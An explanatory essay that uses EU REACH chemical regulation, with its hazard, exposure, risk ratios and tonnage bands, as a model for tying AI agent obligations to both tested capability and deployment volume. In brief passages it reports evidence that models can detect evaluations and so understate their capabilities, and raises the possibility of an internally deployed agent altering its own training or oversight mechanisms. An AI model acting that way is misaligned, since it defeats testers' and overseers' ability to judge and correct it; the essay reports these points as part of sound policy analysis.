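# Hazard and Exposure in Chemical Regulation as a Model for AI Agent Obligations

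## Hazard, exposure and risk, and the argument for applying them to AI agents

Toxicologists judge the risk from a substance by its hazard and the exposure to it. Hazard is the substance's built-in capacity to cause harm. Exposure is how much of the substance reaches people, systems or the environment, how often and under what conditions. Risk is the likelihood and severity of the resulting harm. The European Union's main chemicals law builds on this distinction, and since about 2020 some writers have asked whether AI law could borrow from it.

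Paracetamol is an everyday example of how exposure can vary while the hazard stays the same. Every tablet of a given strength has the same capacity to damage the liver. *From Toxins Targeting Ligand Gated Ion Channels to Therapeutic Molecules*, a review of toxins as possible medicines, notes that widely used drugs of this kind can be highly toxic at relatively moderate doses. A sealed packet in a cupboard exposes nobody. A normal dose exposes one person to an amount that a healthy liver can clear, while an overdose can overwhelm it.

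The idea goes back to Paracelsus, a sixteenth-century German-Swiss physician. His critics objected that the inorganic substances he prescribed were too toxic to be medicines. In his Third Defense of 1538, which the medical review *Colchicine* quotes, he answered that all things are poison and that "solely the dose determines that a thing is not a poison". Scientists now debate how far his rule holds, and lawmakers still argue over whether some substances are hazardous enough to restrict at any dose.

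*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay on the history of American environmental health law, describes how federal agencies in the 1970s drew very different risk estimates from the same studies. In 1983 a US National Research Council report, commonly known as the Red Book, gave them a common procedure in which they identify the hazard, work out how harm changes with dose, estimate the exposure, and combine the results into a description of the risk. The Red Book also separated that assessment from the decision about what to do. European assessors follow similar steps and often finish by dividing the estimated exposure by a level at which they expect no harm.

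REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals, turned this reasoning into duties on companies. According to the European Commission's *REACH Regulation* page, a company that makes or imports more than one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency, identify the risks and indicate how it manages them. The data the company must supply increase in bands with its yearly tonnage. Under the older rules, public authorities were largely responsible for assessing substances already on the market, but had little safety information about most of them. REACH moved the burden of proof to the firms that make and sell the chemicals, under the slogan "no data, no market". *No data, no market* (2023), a critique by the environmental law organisation ClientEarth, explains that authorities were supposed to spend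 far less effort finding out what to regulate, because companies would supply information on properties and uses. ClientEarth complains that the information requirements were too vague, and left out too many substances, for this to happen.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, makes a parallel case for AI. It draws on Judge Weeramantry's dissent in the 1995 *Nuclear Tests* litigation. He argued that a party threatening irreversible damage may hold most of the information about the threat and should therefore carry the burden of proof. The paper would keep AI products off the market until their developers fully understand the potential adverse effects. This is much stricter than REACH, which lets a company sell less than a tonne of a substance a year without registering it.

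### Agents, capability evaluations and triggers

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to take actions such as running code, calling online services or sending messages. Each action it takes through a tool is a tool call. By analogy with a chemical, an agent's hazard is its built-in capacity to cause harm, and its exposure is how much it acts, how often, and on which people and systems. Some of the AI literature uses "hazard" differently. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm, which would include a cyberattack. In the toxicologist's sense, the hazard is the agent's ability to carry out the attack, whether or not one happens.

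A capability evaluation tests what an agent can do when testers draw out its abilities as fully as possible. They might give it access to a deliberately insecure practice network and count the machines it breaks into. A trigger is a measured condition, such as one tonne a year under REACH, that brings a legal or voluntary duty into force once it is met. The simplest triggers for agents would rest on capability alone or adoption alone, and either can take effect at the wrong time.

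If capability triggered the duties, a laboratory that ran a powerful agent for a week on a sealed network would owe the same duties as a firm that sold the agent to a million customers, for a tiny fraction of the exposure. Developers also build many models that no outsider ever uses. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) note that OpenAI released only some of the GPT-3 family to the public. They recommend registration just before public release, partly to spare developers the paperwork on models they never release and partly because release lets far more people find ways to exploit a model.

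The same trigger can come too late for a mediocre agent in very wide use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes systemic risks, including single points of failure, that stem from widespread deployment and not only from what a model can do. If half the hospitals in a country booked operations through one unremarkable agent, an ordinary fault could do serious damage even though no capability test had raised an alarm. Testers can also misjudge the capability itself. The report cites evidence that models can often detect an evaluation, so tests might understate the harm a model could do in real use.

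Relying on adoption alone has the opposite weakness. A scheduling agent that can only read calendars and suggest meeting times might make a hundred million tool calls a year and hurt hardly anyone, yet a rule based only on volume would require the heaviest testing for it. The most capable agents, on the other hand, may have no public users at all. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis since updated, cites a 2026 finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that developers' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones. During those two months, an internal model would have no customers to count. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and colleagues, 2025), a study of how developers use AI systems inside their own companies, raises the possibility that such an agent could have permission to alter its own training or the mechanisms that oversee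 it.

Evidence that a chemical is harmful may reach the public only after the chemical is in wide use. Around 1961, toxicologists at DuPont saw that low doses of PFAS, a group of very persistent synthetic chemicals, seemed to enlarge rats' livers. The company suppressed the evidence, according to *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, and by the time public research had caught up, PFAS were in raincoats, food packaging and drinking water. A law that required testing of AI agents only after mass adoption would create the same delay.

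### Who has compared chemicals law with AI

Leigh Dodds made an early direct comparison in a 2020 blog post, *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?* Dodds took REACH as a model for regulating well-defined applications such as facial recognition and autonomous vehicles. Companies would register their systems with standard documentation, test them by agreed protocols and demonstrate their safety to agreed standards. They would also pool data and costs, as firms registering the same chemical do to avoid repeating animal tests, and after some years their trained models might become available to others. Dodds called the post a thought experiment and listed several difficulties, including that few AI applications may need similar enough data to make sharing worthwhile. The proposal does not include REACH's tonnage bands, which tie duties to volume.

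McKernon and colleagues also cite REACH as one of several precedents for a national register of AI models. Unlike REACH's tonnage thresholds, their conditions for entry concern how a model was made or what it can do. A developer would register a model if it was trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations or on at least 10<sup>14</sup> tokens (the fragments of text a model learns from), or if it runs with at least 10<sup>12</sup> active parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). A lower threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations would apply to models trained mainly on data from fields such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or shown to make work in those fields easier. McKernon and colleagues would have preferred to rely on capability evaluations, but judged them inadequate for this purpose in 2024 and used computing power, data and size as proxies.

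Other writers have borrowed from the rules on who may obtain a chemical. EU law requires suppliers of certain chemicals that can be used to make bombs to check that a buyer has a legitimate purpose. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) suggests that companies providing large AI models might likewise vet or license customers who want to modify the models significantly, and report suspicious activity.

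Stix and colleagues draw on exposure more directly. They looked at American rules for test-marketing a new chemical, which require the manufacturer to tell the Environmental Protection Agency the maximum quantity it will make, the maximum number of people who may receive the substance and the maximum number who may be exposed to it. The manufacturer must also show that the trial poses no unreasonable risk. Stix and colleagues use these limits as a model for company policies that restrict who may use an AI system before release, and for what. Of the borrowings described here, this is the closest to a cap on exposure, though it covers only the period before a product reaches the market.

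*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* uses REACH to interpret an existing law, the EU's AI Act, which exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research and development but does not define the term. REACH defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. On that reading, the exemption could cover models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the failure in the laboratory. The paper questions whether small scale is a mark of science, given projects the size of the Large Hadron Collider, and it proposes no AI equivalent of the one-tonne limit.

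Other papers adopt the method of risk assessment without the legal duties. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) expresses risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability, where vulnerability means susceptibility to damage and the multiplication sign stands only for some kind of interaction. In its example, the owner of a chemical plant can reduce hazard by switching to less dangerous chemicals, exposure by building far from towns, and vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing. For AI, the paper assigns research on making systems inherently less hazardous to the first term, monitoring to exposure, and robustness against attacks and unusual situations to vulnerability. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) adds response, meaning any measures that counter the hazard. It also repeats the criticism that the AI Act, by classing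 systems as high-risk according to their intended use, leaves little room to adjust when circumstances change.

The doubts about such borrowing come partly from the same writers. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* recommends the Red Book's separation of assessment from decision, and more attention to harms that build up slowly. But it concedes that the set of chemicals to regulate is reasonably finite, whereas AI models keep multiplying and a small modification can change how safe one is. Limits on systems that produce text and images also raise questions of free expression that limits on solvents do not. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, treats risk regulation as a legal transplant that carries "policy baggage" from the fields where it developed. It tends to rest on the assumption that people will use the technology and that the task is to fix it,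 it works badly for harms that are hard to quantify, and it can present political choices as technical ones. The last criticism matters for any scheme of thresholds, since somebody has to choose where to set them. Goodman, writing in the journal *Critical AI*, compares analogies with nuclear weapons, consumer products, pharmaceuticals and environmental pollution, and expects the law to borrow from many precedents without committing to one.

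Few people have worked out the comparison for AI agents. In the chemical comparisons above, nobody bases duties on the yearly volume of agent activity, the way REACH bases them on yearly tonnage, or on volume and tested capability together.

### The argument in four premises

The case for doing so can nonetheless be put briefly. It has four premises.

1. Harm from agents depends on what they can do and on how much and where they act. The same agent poses one risk when it drafts letters for a single office and another when it has access to the payment systems of a thousand banks.
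2. Both can be measured. Capability evaluations would supply one figure. The other would come from records of deployment, such as tool calls or running hours per year, together with some account of the people, organisations and systems that the agent's actions can affect.
3. Bands can track how the two combine. Legislators would divide capability into levels and deployment into ranges, and place in one band the combinations that carry roughly the same risk. REACH's tonnage bands divide up volume only, so the second dimension would be new.
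4. Duties attached to the bands would reduce harm in time. A low band might require no more than registration, and a high one independent testing, continuous monitoring or limits on the tools an agent may use. The duties have to take effect before the harm does, and companies have to be able to meet them.

If all four hold, lawmakers have good reason to set duties on AI agents according to both tested capability and measured deployment. If testers could measure capability but nobody could measure deployment, the law would have to rely on a capability trigger, with all its faults. If the duties took effect only after an agent had spread as widely as PFAS did, accurate bands would do little for the people already harmed.

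## How a chemical safety assessment compares exposure with a safe level

The third premise, that bands can track how hazard and exposure combine, requires a way to combine them. Chemical assessors divide the estimated exposure by a level at which they expect no harm. The procedure is in *Annex I General Provisions for Assessing Substances and Preparing Chemical Safety Reports* (2018), the part of REACH that sets out how registrants (the companies that must register a substance) show that they have its risks under control. Registrants must carry out this assessment and record it in a chemical safety report for substances they register at 10 tonnes or more a year.

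The registrant first assesses the hazard by checking whether the substance can harm human health or the environment, whether it can burn or explode, and whether it persists and builds up in living things. If the substance meets any of the listed hazard criteria, the registrant then estimates exposure and characterises the risk. Otherwise, the assessment ends there.

### From test results to a safe level

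Toxicologists give groups of animals different doses and look for the highest dose at which they see no harmful effect. The registrant gathers these results, along with any evidence from people, cell tests and similar substances. If several studies cover the same effect, Annex I normally requires the registrant to use the one that raises the most concern and to justify any other choice.

A dose that does not harm laboratory rats may still harm a person. The registrant therefore divides the no-effect dose by assessment factors, which are safety margins for what the tests leave uncertain. The result is the derived no-effect level (DNEL), which human exposure should not exceed. In setting it, the registrant has to allow for differences between species and between individuals, scatter in the experimental data, the severity of the effect and the sensitivity of the people exposed. Annex I does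 not fix the size of the factors for human health. If, for example, rats show no effect at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day and the registrant uses a combined factor of 100, the DNEL is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram a day.

One substance can need several DNELs because people differ in their route of exposure, how long they are exposed and how sensitive they are. For example, a worker may breathe a solvent vapour every shift, while a child may swallow traces of it in drinking water. Under the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) *Guidance on Information Requirements and Chemical Safety Assessment Part E* (2016), the registrant compares each pattern of exposure with the lowest DNEL that applies to it, because a level low enough to prevent the most sensitive effect should prevent the others too.

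The environmental counterpart is the predicted no-effect concentration (PNEC), for which Annex I does give typical factors. A registrant with only short-term tests on species from three levels of the food chain, such as algae, water fleas and fish, takes the lowest concentration that killed or otherwise affected half the organisms and divides it by 1,000. With long-term tests on three such species, it divides the lowest of the three no-effect concentrations by only 10, because longer and more extensive tests leave less uncertainty. Limited data therefore tend to produce a stricter safe level, which gives companies some reason to pay for better tests.

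### Exposure scenarios and estimates

How much of a substance reaches people or rivers depends on how its buyers use it. The registrant describes each use in an exposure scenario, a set of conditions that it expects to keep the risk under control. ECHA's *Guidance on Information Requirements and Chemical Safety Assessment Part D* (2016) divides these into operational conditions, such as the amount used, task length or process temperature, and risk management measures, such as extraction fans, a certain type of glove or wastewater treatment. The registrant writes scenarios for its own operations and for every customer use it intends to support. Customers receive the relevant scenarios with the safety data sheet, which contains instructions for handling the chemical.

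The registrant then estimates exposure, assuming that everybody follows the scenario. If a paint shop switches off its extraction fan, its workers may breathe in far more of the substance than the chemical safety report predicts. The assessment also covers only normal operation. ECHA's Part E excludes faults and accidents, and refers to the Seveso directive, a separate law on major accidents at sites holding more than set quantities of dangerous substances.

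The registrant can use good measurements where they exist, for instance from workplace air or river water. Otherwise it uses a model. The most common one for the environment is EUSES, the European Union System for the Evaluation of Substances. ECHA's *Guidance on information requirements and Chemical Safety Assessment Chapter R.16* (2016) explains how to apply it and supplies default figures. The registrant multiplies the amount used by a release factor, the fraction that escapes to air, water or soil. It then subtracts what sewage treatment removes and accounts for dilution in river water to get a predicted environmental concentration. The town and river in the model are hypothetical, with features ECHA chose to represent a typical or reasonably bad case for Europe.

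### From tonnes to a risk ratio

Suppose 100 tonnes of a household cleaner ingredient are sold across the EU each year, and all of it goes down the drain. ECHA's Chapter R.16 classes this as a widespread use and assumes that one region of 20 million people accounts for 10% of it. In proportion to its population, a standard town of 10,000 people uses a fraction of 0.0005 of the region's amount. ECHA multiplies that fraction by four, to 0.002, to allow for heavier use in some places or seasons, as happens with antifreeze in car window-washing fluid. At 200 litres per person, the town produces 2,000 cubic metres of wastewater a day, which the river dilutes tenfold.

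Suppose also that the registrant has only short-term tests, and that the most sensitive species had a half-lethal concentration of 5 milligrams per litre. Dividing by 1,000 gives a PNEC of 5 micrograms per litre (µg/l). To keep the arithmetic simple, the example leaves out removal by the sewage works and the river's background concentration, both of which ECHA would normally include.

| Step | 100 tonnes a year | 1,000 tonnes a year |
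|---|---|---|
| Region's share (× 0.1) | 10 tonnes a year | 100 tonnes a year |
| Town's share, with the allowance for peaks (× 0.002) | 20 kg a year | 200 kg a year |
| Daily release to the sewer (÷ 365) | 55 g | 548 g |
| Concentration in wastewater (÷ 2,000 m³) | 27 µg/l | 274 µg/l |
| Concentration in the river (÷ 10) | 2.7 µg/l | 27 µg/l |
| Risk ratio (÷ PNEC of 5 µg/l) | 0.55 | 5.5 |

The last line gives the risk characterisation ratio (risk ratio), which is the estimated exposure divided by the DNEL or PNEC. If the ratio is below 1, the registrant may treat the risk as adequately controlled. The cleaner's ratio is below 1 at 100 tonnes and above 1 at 1,000. Every step is a multiplication or a division, so the ratio rises in proportion to the tonnage and reaches 1 at about 182 tonnes.

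That proportion holds only while the use stays the same. If factories bought the 100 tonnes as a processing aid, ECHA would start by assuming that a single site uses all of it within 20 days, or 5 tonnes a day. If all of that entered the same sewer and river, the ratio would be 50,000. A largely closed industrial process may release less than 0.0001% of what it uses, which would bring the ratio below 0.05. The substance, safe level and yearly tonnage are the same in both cases, but exposure differs by a factor of a million, so volume is a poor measure of exposure unless the assessor also knows how people use the substance.

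### Repeating the assessment until the ratio falls below 1

If the ratio is above 1, Annex I allows the registrant to improve the hazard data, make the exposure estimate more precise, or tighten the conditions of use, and then calculate again. In the 1,000-tonne case, the registrant has to bring the ratio down from 5.5 to 1 or below.

It could pay for long-term tests. If the lowest no-effect concentration turned out to be 300 µg/l, dividing by 10 would give a PNEC of 30 µg/l and a ratio of 0.91. But a result of 20 µg/l would lower the PNEC to 2 µg/l and raise the ratio to about 14, and even the 100-tonne case would then fail.

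The registrant could also refine the exposure estimate by accounting for what sewage treatment removes. ECHA's Chapter R.16 gives the example of a readily biodegradable substance, 12% of which passes through treatment into the river. If the cleaning ingredient behaved the same way, its ratio would drop from 5.5 to 0.66. If the registrant had evidence that people use the cleaner evenly across the region and the year, it could remove the fourfold allowance for peaks. That alone would lower the ratio from 5.5 to about 1.4.

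Stricter conditions of use can reduce the amount of a chemical that reaches the river, which better tests and estimates cannot do. For a factory, the registrant can include measures such as on-site wastewater treatment or an enclosed process in the exposure scenario. It has fewer options for a household cleaner, because people won't install treatment units in their homes, and it might have to limit how much it sells for that use. Under ECHA's Part E, measures must be ones that people can carry out in practice. While the registrant waits for further test results, Annex I requires it to put interim measures in place and recommend them to its customers.

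Some uses will fail the assessment no matter how often the registrant repeats the calculation. According to ECHA's Part D, a registrant that rejects a use to protect health or the environment must advise against it, with reasons, in the safety data sheet and the registration. When the assessment succeeds, customers receive the exposure scenario from the last round, which gives instructions for safe use.

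Letting a company repeat its own assessment until it passes has an obvious weakness. The company has a strong reason to look for mistakes that make the ratio too high, but much less reason to keep looking once the ratio is below 1. The rule about using the most worrying study limits this problem on the hazard side. On the exposure side, the main protection is that the default figures are meant to be cautious and the registrant has to document any departure from them.

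### What the ratio measures

People often summarise risk as "hazard times exposure". In a chemical safety assessment the phrase is shorthand for a division:

risk ratio = exposure ÷ safe level = exposure × (1 ÷ safe level)

The term in brackets is a measure of potency. A substance with a PNEC of 5 µg/l has a potency of 0.2 per µg/l, and multiplying the exposure of 2.7 µg/l by 0.2 gives the same 0.55 as before. Halving the safe level has the same effect on the ratio as doubling the exposure. Hazard multiplies exposure in this limited sense, but only after toxicologists have expressed the hazard as a dose in the same units as the exposure.

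The ratio of 5.5 in the 1,000-tonne case means that the registrant has failed to show that the risk is under control, not that damage will follow. There may be no harm at all, because the river contains 27 µg/l of the cleaning ingredient, about 180 times less than the concentration that killed half the individuals of the most sensitive species in the short-term tests. The ratio also doesn't measure the probability or amount of harm. A ratio of 0.55 does not mean a 55% chance of harm, and a ratio of 5.5 does not mean that ten times as many fish will die as at 0.55.

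For the same reason, equal ratios can represent very different harms. At twice its DNEL, one substance might cause a mild rash in a few people, while another might damage unborn children. Severity enters the calculation only through the choice of assessment factors. The ratio shows whether exposure exceeds the safe level and by how much, but not how quickly harm grows above that level, which depends on the shape of the dose-response curve.

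Applying this test to AI agents would require a threshold like the PNEC, in addition to a capability score and a count of tool calls. The threshold would be the level of activity below which testers expect an agent of a given capability to do no harm.

### When there is no safe level

Toxicologists cannot always find a safe level. Some substances that cause cancer or mutations may carry some risk at any dose. Others probably have a threshold, but the available tests do not show where it is. In both cases, Annex I requires a qualitative assessment of how likely the conditions of use are to prevent the effect.

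ECHA's Part E sorts such hazards into high, moderate and low bands. The band depends on whether a threshold could exist in theory, how serious the effect is and, if known, how potent the substance is. Substances that can cause allergic reactions in the lungs go in the high band, and registrants should contain them strictly. A moderate skin allergen needs good control. A substance that irritates only the skin goes in the low band. Controls get stricter as the hazard increases, and the registrant doesn't calculate a ratio. Many substances have a safe level for some effects but not for others, so the registrant often has to make both kinds of assessment.

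For some carcinogens, if the data allow, the registrant can use an intermediate method and derive a minimal-effect level, at which the risk is very low but not zero. One way is to assume that cancer risk is proportional to dose and calculate the dose that corresponds to a chosen lifetime risk. ECHA suggests indicative risks of one in 100,000 for workers and one in a million for the general population, but notes that no EU law sets a tolerable level. Under this assumption, twice the dose means twice the risk, so the comparison does relate to probability. Unlike exposure below a DNEL, however, exposure below a minimal-effect level does not legally count as adequate control.

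Fire and explosion need yet another approach because there is no dose to compare with a safe level. The test in Annex I is whether the likelihood and severity of such an event are negligible. According to ECHA's Part E, a fire or explosion can always be severe, so registrants should concentrate on making one unlikely. For a flammable liquid, they might keep ignition sources away and ventilate the room.

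For persistent substances that build up in living things, Annex I treats long-term estimates of both their effects and people's exposure to them as too unreliable for the usual comparison. The registrant must instead estimate emissions and minimise them, and cannot stop at a ratio just below 1.

### How uncertain the figures are

The numbers behind a risk ratio can be wrong by more than the tenfold difference between the two columns of the example. The assessment factor of 1,000 is a convention, and the true ratio between a short-term lethal concentration and a harmless long-term one may be 20 for one substance and far larger for another. ECHA's Part E acknowledges that the whole comparison of exposure with hazard depends heavily on expert judgement and asks assessors to explain their assumptions.

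Release factors can be just as uncertain. Until 2016, ECHA used a default release to water of 1% for indoor uses that leave a substance in or on an article, such as dyeing cloth or painting a wall. That year it raised the default to 30% for processes that use a lot of water, such as dyeing, and to 5% for others, such as painting, because it had left several relevant processes out of the original figure. Since the ratio rises in proportion to the release, a dye that passed with a ratio of 0.1 under the old default would fail with a ratio of 3 under the new one. ECHA advised registrants to consider updating any assessment that the correction made invalid.

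Rivers vary even more, with dilution factors that range from 1, where a riverbed is dry in summer, to 100,000, according to ECHA's Chapter R.16. ECHA's default of 10 may be too high for Great Britain, where rivers tend to be small compared with the treated sewage that flows into them. *Exploration of potential GB-specific modifications to the EUSES model for UK REACH* (Barnes, Crookes and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Environment Agency in England, proposed a dilution factor of 3 in some circumstances. That change alone would move the 100-tonne example from a pass at 0.55 to a fail at about 1.8. When Barnes and colleagues replaced a wider set of defaults with British values, predicted concentrations near the point of release rose for most of the substances and parts of the environment they modelled. This is evidence that defaults meant to be cautious do not always err on the safe side.

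Monitoring can expose such errors. If measured concentrations are far above the calculated ones, ECHA suggests looking for sources the model missed. These include other companies that sell the same substance, since a registrant may assess only its own tonnage. If ten companies each sold 100 tonnes of the cleaning ingredient, each could report a ratio of 0.55 while the true ratio in the river was 5.5. But not every substance has representative measurements, and Barnes and colleagues listed comparing the model's results with monitoring data among the work still to do.

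Errors of threefold or thirtyfold are similar in size to the width of a REACH tonnage band, which is typically a factor of ten. Narrower bands would imply more precision than the exposure estimates have.

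## What the REACH tonnage bands require and how well they have worked

REACH has four tonnage bands, which begin at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year. Registrants in higher bands must find out more about their substances. Article 12 of the legal text, *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), matches each band to an annex of tests, from Annex VII for the lowest band to Annex X for the highest. The requirements are cumulative, so a company that makes 1,000 tonnes a year must provide the data required by all four annexes. At 10 tonnes a year or more, Article 14 also requires a chemical safety report.

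| Tonnes a year per registrant | Data required | Examples of what the band adds | Safety report | Deadline for substances already on sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Annex VII, or only its physical and chemical part for some older substances | Mutations in bacteria; short-term harm to water fleas; biodegradability | No | 2018 |
| 10 to 100 | Annexes VII and VIII | 28-day study of repeated doses in rats; screening for harm to reproduction; short-term harm to fish | Yes | 2018 |
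| 100 to 1,000 | Annexes VII to IX | 90-day study of repeated doses; harm to the unborn; long-term harm to water fleas and fish | Yes | 2013 |
| 1,000 and over | Annexes VII to X | Study of fertility and of the next generation; harm to the unborn in a second species; long-term harm to animals living in sediment | Yes | 2010 |

The tests in the lower annexes are short and mostly detect quick effects, such as the death of water fleas within two days. The upper annexes cover harm that takes months or a generation to appear. Toxicologists who dose rats for 90 days, for instance, may find liver damage that a 28-day study would miss. The required tests can therefore fail to detect slow harm until some company handles 100 tonnes of the substance a year.

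The annexes set only a minimum. Registrants must also submit any other relevant information they hold (ECHA, *Steps to gather information for low tonnage substances*, 2017). For example, a company that registers a substance at 2 tonnes a year must report its own research linking the substance to cancer, even though Annex VII does not require a cancer study.

Companies can run the tests in Annexes VII and VIII without prior approval. For those in Annexes IX and X, they must send ECHA a proposal and wait for its decision, partly because these tests use many animals. A first registration at 100 tonnes may therefore contain a proposal for a 90-day study instead of its results. A company that grows past 100 tonnes must immediately tell ECHA what further data it needs, but Article 12 does not require it to stop selling in the meantime. Data on slower harms can therefore arrive well after a substance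 passes the tonnage threshold that requires them, because ECHA must first decide on the proposal and the laboratory must then run the tests.

### Who counts the tonnes

According to ECHA's *Guidance on registration* (2021), each registrant adds up how much of a substance it expects to make and import in a calendar year, across all sites of the same legal entity. If it imports the substance in several mixtures, such as paints, it multiplies the amount of each mixture by the substance's share of it and adds the results.

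Most of these figures are already in the company's books, and an inspector can check them against production logs, invoices and customs records without any laboratory measurements. A foreign manufacturer may appoint a representative in the EU to register on its behalf, and Article 8 requires that representative to keep up-to-date records of the quantities imported and the customers supplied. An exposure estimate, by contrast, depends on release factors and river flows that may be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

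A company's tonnage band depends much more on how much of a substance it supplies than on how much escapes. ECHA gives the example of a company that imports three kinds of article, each containing 60 tonnes of a substance. The first is not designed to release the substance, the second releases 40 tonnes in normal use, and the third releases 10. The company leaves out the first article but counts all 60 tonnes in each of the others. The total of 120 tonnes puts it in the 100 to 1,000 tonne band, although the articles release only 50 tonnes.

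Tonnage for uses that other laws cover does not count toward the total. A company that makes 120 tonnes of magnesium hydroxide and sells 70 for medicines registers the remaining 50, so it needs the data for the 10 to 100 tonne band.

Companies that register the same substance normally submit their hazard data together and share the cost, but under Article 11 each needs only the data for its own band. Ten importers with 9 tonnes each would put 90 tonnes on the market, and none of them would have to write a chemical safety report.

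### Duties to know and duties to control

Crossing a tonnage threshold increases what a company must know about a substance, but does not by itself require the company to fit an extraction fan or sell less. The controls it needs depend on its chemical safety assessment, because Article 14 requires registrants to identify and apply measures that adequately control the risks they have found, and to recommend them to customers where suitable.

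Companies in the same tonnage band must meet the same testing requirements but can need very different controls. Suppose two companies each make 50 tonnes of a different substance. Both need the data in Annexes VII and VIII, and both must write a safety report. One substance meets none of the hazard criteria, so its maker's assessment ends there. The other damages the lungs, so its maker must also write exposure scenarios and calculate risk ratios, and may have to enclose its mixing tanks. Conversely, factories that use 50 and 5,000 tonnes of the same solvent may need identical ventilation if their workers would breathe in the same amount.

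The order in which companies learn things explains this division. A firm knows its tonnage before it has tested anything, so a regulator can use tonnage to decide how much testing to demand. The firm cannot choose sensible controls until it knows what the substance does and how people use it.

Volume also roughly indicates how much testing a manufacturer can afford for a chemical. If a set of tests cost €1 million, it would add €1 per kilogram to the cost of a single year's output at 1,000 tonnes, and €100 per kilogram at 10 tonnes. Many low-volume chemicals would disappear from the market if their makers had to pay for the full set. Affordability is therefore one reason for tonnage bands, and it would apply even if tonnage and exposure were unrelated.

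The bands sketched earlier for AI agents mix the two kinds of duty, since they run from registration at the bottom to limits on tools at the top. REACH is a precedent for basing the amount of testing a developer must do on the volume of deployment. It offers much weaker support for using volume to determine which tools an agent may use, because in chemicals law the comparable decision depends on the results of the assessment.

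One link between the two duties does depend on tonnage. Below 10 tonnes, REACH does not require the chemical safety assessment that registrants would otherwise use to derive controls. Employers must still assess risks to their workers under a separate directive, and REACH controls some especially hazardous substances at any volume.

### A sealed process and a consumer spray

We can use two hypothetical substances to test how well tonnage approximates exposure. A chemical plant buys 5,000 tonnes a year of the first, a fluid that circulates in sealed equipment. A small firm uses 8 tonnes a year of the second in a waterproofing spray for shoes, which people apply in their hallways.

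If the sealed equipment loses 0.0001% of the fluid, the low release that ECHA considers possible for a largely closed process, 5 kilograms escape each year. Nearly all of the 8,000 kilograms in the spray ends up in the air or on people's floors and shoes, so the spray releases about 1,600 times as much, and does so close to people's faces. Tonnage alone would still put the fluid in the highest band and the spray in the lowest.

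This matters a great deal for the spray, because people breathe it in. In the short-term poisoning test that Annex VII requires, rats receive the substance by mouth. The corresponding inhalation test is required only from 10 tonnes, under Annex VIII, and Annex VII requires no repeated-dose study. The standard data for the spray may therefore include no inhalation test. The firm also does not have to estimate how much its customers inhale. It only has to supply the brief exposure information that Article 10 requires for the 1 to 10 tonne band.

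Tonnage is still useful because, for a given use, release rises roughly in proportion to it, as it did for the household cleaner. But a change of use can alter exposure by far more than the thousandfold difference between 1 and 1,000 tonnes. REACH therefore contains several rules that adjust the bands for hazard and use.

### Adjustments for hazard

REACH came into force in 2007, and Article 23 gave companies between three and eleven years to register the substances they already sold. The deadlines took account of known hazards as well as volume. Substances at 1,000 tonnes or more had to be registered by December 2010, those at 100 tonnes or more by June 2013, and the rest, down to 1 tonne, by June 2018.

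The 2010 deadline applied at lower volumes to two groups of substances: those that are carcinogenic, mutagenic or toxic to reproduction (CMR), from 1 tonne a year, and those very toxic to aquatic life with possible long-term effects, from 100 tonnes a year. A firm selling 2 tonnes of a known carcinogen a year therefore had the same deadline as one selling 2,000 tonnes of detergent.

This rule could only speed up the registration of substances that authorities or companies had already classified as hazardous. If a company made 2 tonnes a year of a carcinogen that nobody had tested, it could wait until 2018 to register it. A regulator that ranks products by known hazard will always have this problem with products that nobody has examined. Volume at least gives it another reason to examine them, because anyone can measure volume before testing.

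Test results can also trigger further testing requirements. ECHA's *Decision on a Compliance Check* for one epichlorohydrin-based product required even registrants in the lowest band to test for genetic damage in live animals. Annex VII does not require this test of every registrant, but one of its special rules triggered it for this product. The decision also ordered a short-term test on aquatic invertebrates, one of the lowest band's most basic requirements, and gave the companies until 16 July 2026 to supply the data.

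Between 1 and 10 tonnes, Annex III decides which of the older substances need the full Annex VII data. *Criteria for Substances Registered in Quantities Between 1 and 10 Tonnes* (2006) contains two criteria, and a substance that meets either needs the full set:

- Someone can predict that the substance probably belongs in the more certain categories of CMR substance, or that it meets the criteria for persistent substances that build up in living things.
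- The substance has dispersed uses, particularly in consumer products, and someone can predict that it meets the criteria for any health or environmental hazard.

If neither applies, the company supplies only physical and chemical properties, such as melting point and solubility in water, and any other information it already has. Predictions can come from computer models that estimate toxicity from a molecule's structure, so the company can determine whether testing is required without running a test first.

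The second criterion is the closest equivalent in the bands to the joint trigger proposed for agents. It requires the full data when a substance has both a mild hazard and wide consumer use, but not when it has only one of them. The legislators combined two rough yes-or-no judgements instead of using a risk ratio. A severe predicted hazard is enough to require the full data without any evidence on use. The weakness is that if the model misses a hazard, the company may avoid the tests that would have revealed it.

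The shoe spray would meet the second criterion if a model predicted any hazard for it, and its maker would then have to supply the full Annex VII data. But Annex III cannot move a substance into a higher tonnage band, so at 8 tonnes the maker still does not have to produce a safety report, however many people breathe in the spray.

### Adjustments for low exposure

Registrants have more ways to reduce the testing required for high-volume substances with little exposure. Annex XI lets a registrant omit certain tests if it shows that exposure is absent or tightly controlled. The waiver covers the repeated-dose and reproductive studies in Annex VIII and all the tests in Annexes IX and X. It does not cover Annex VII, so some hazard data remain compulsory even if nobody is exposed to the substance.

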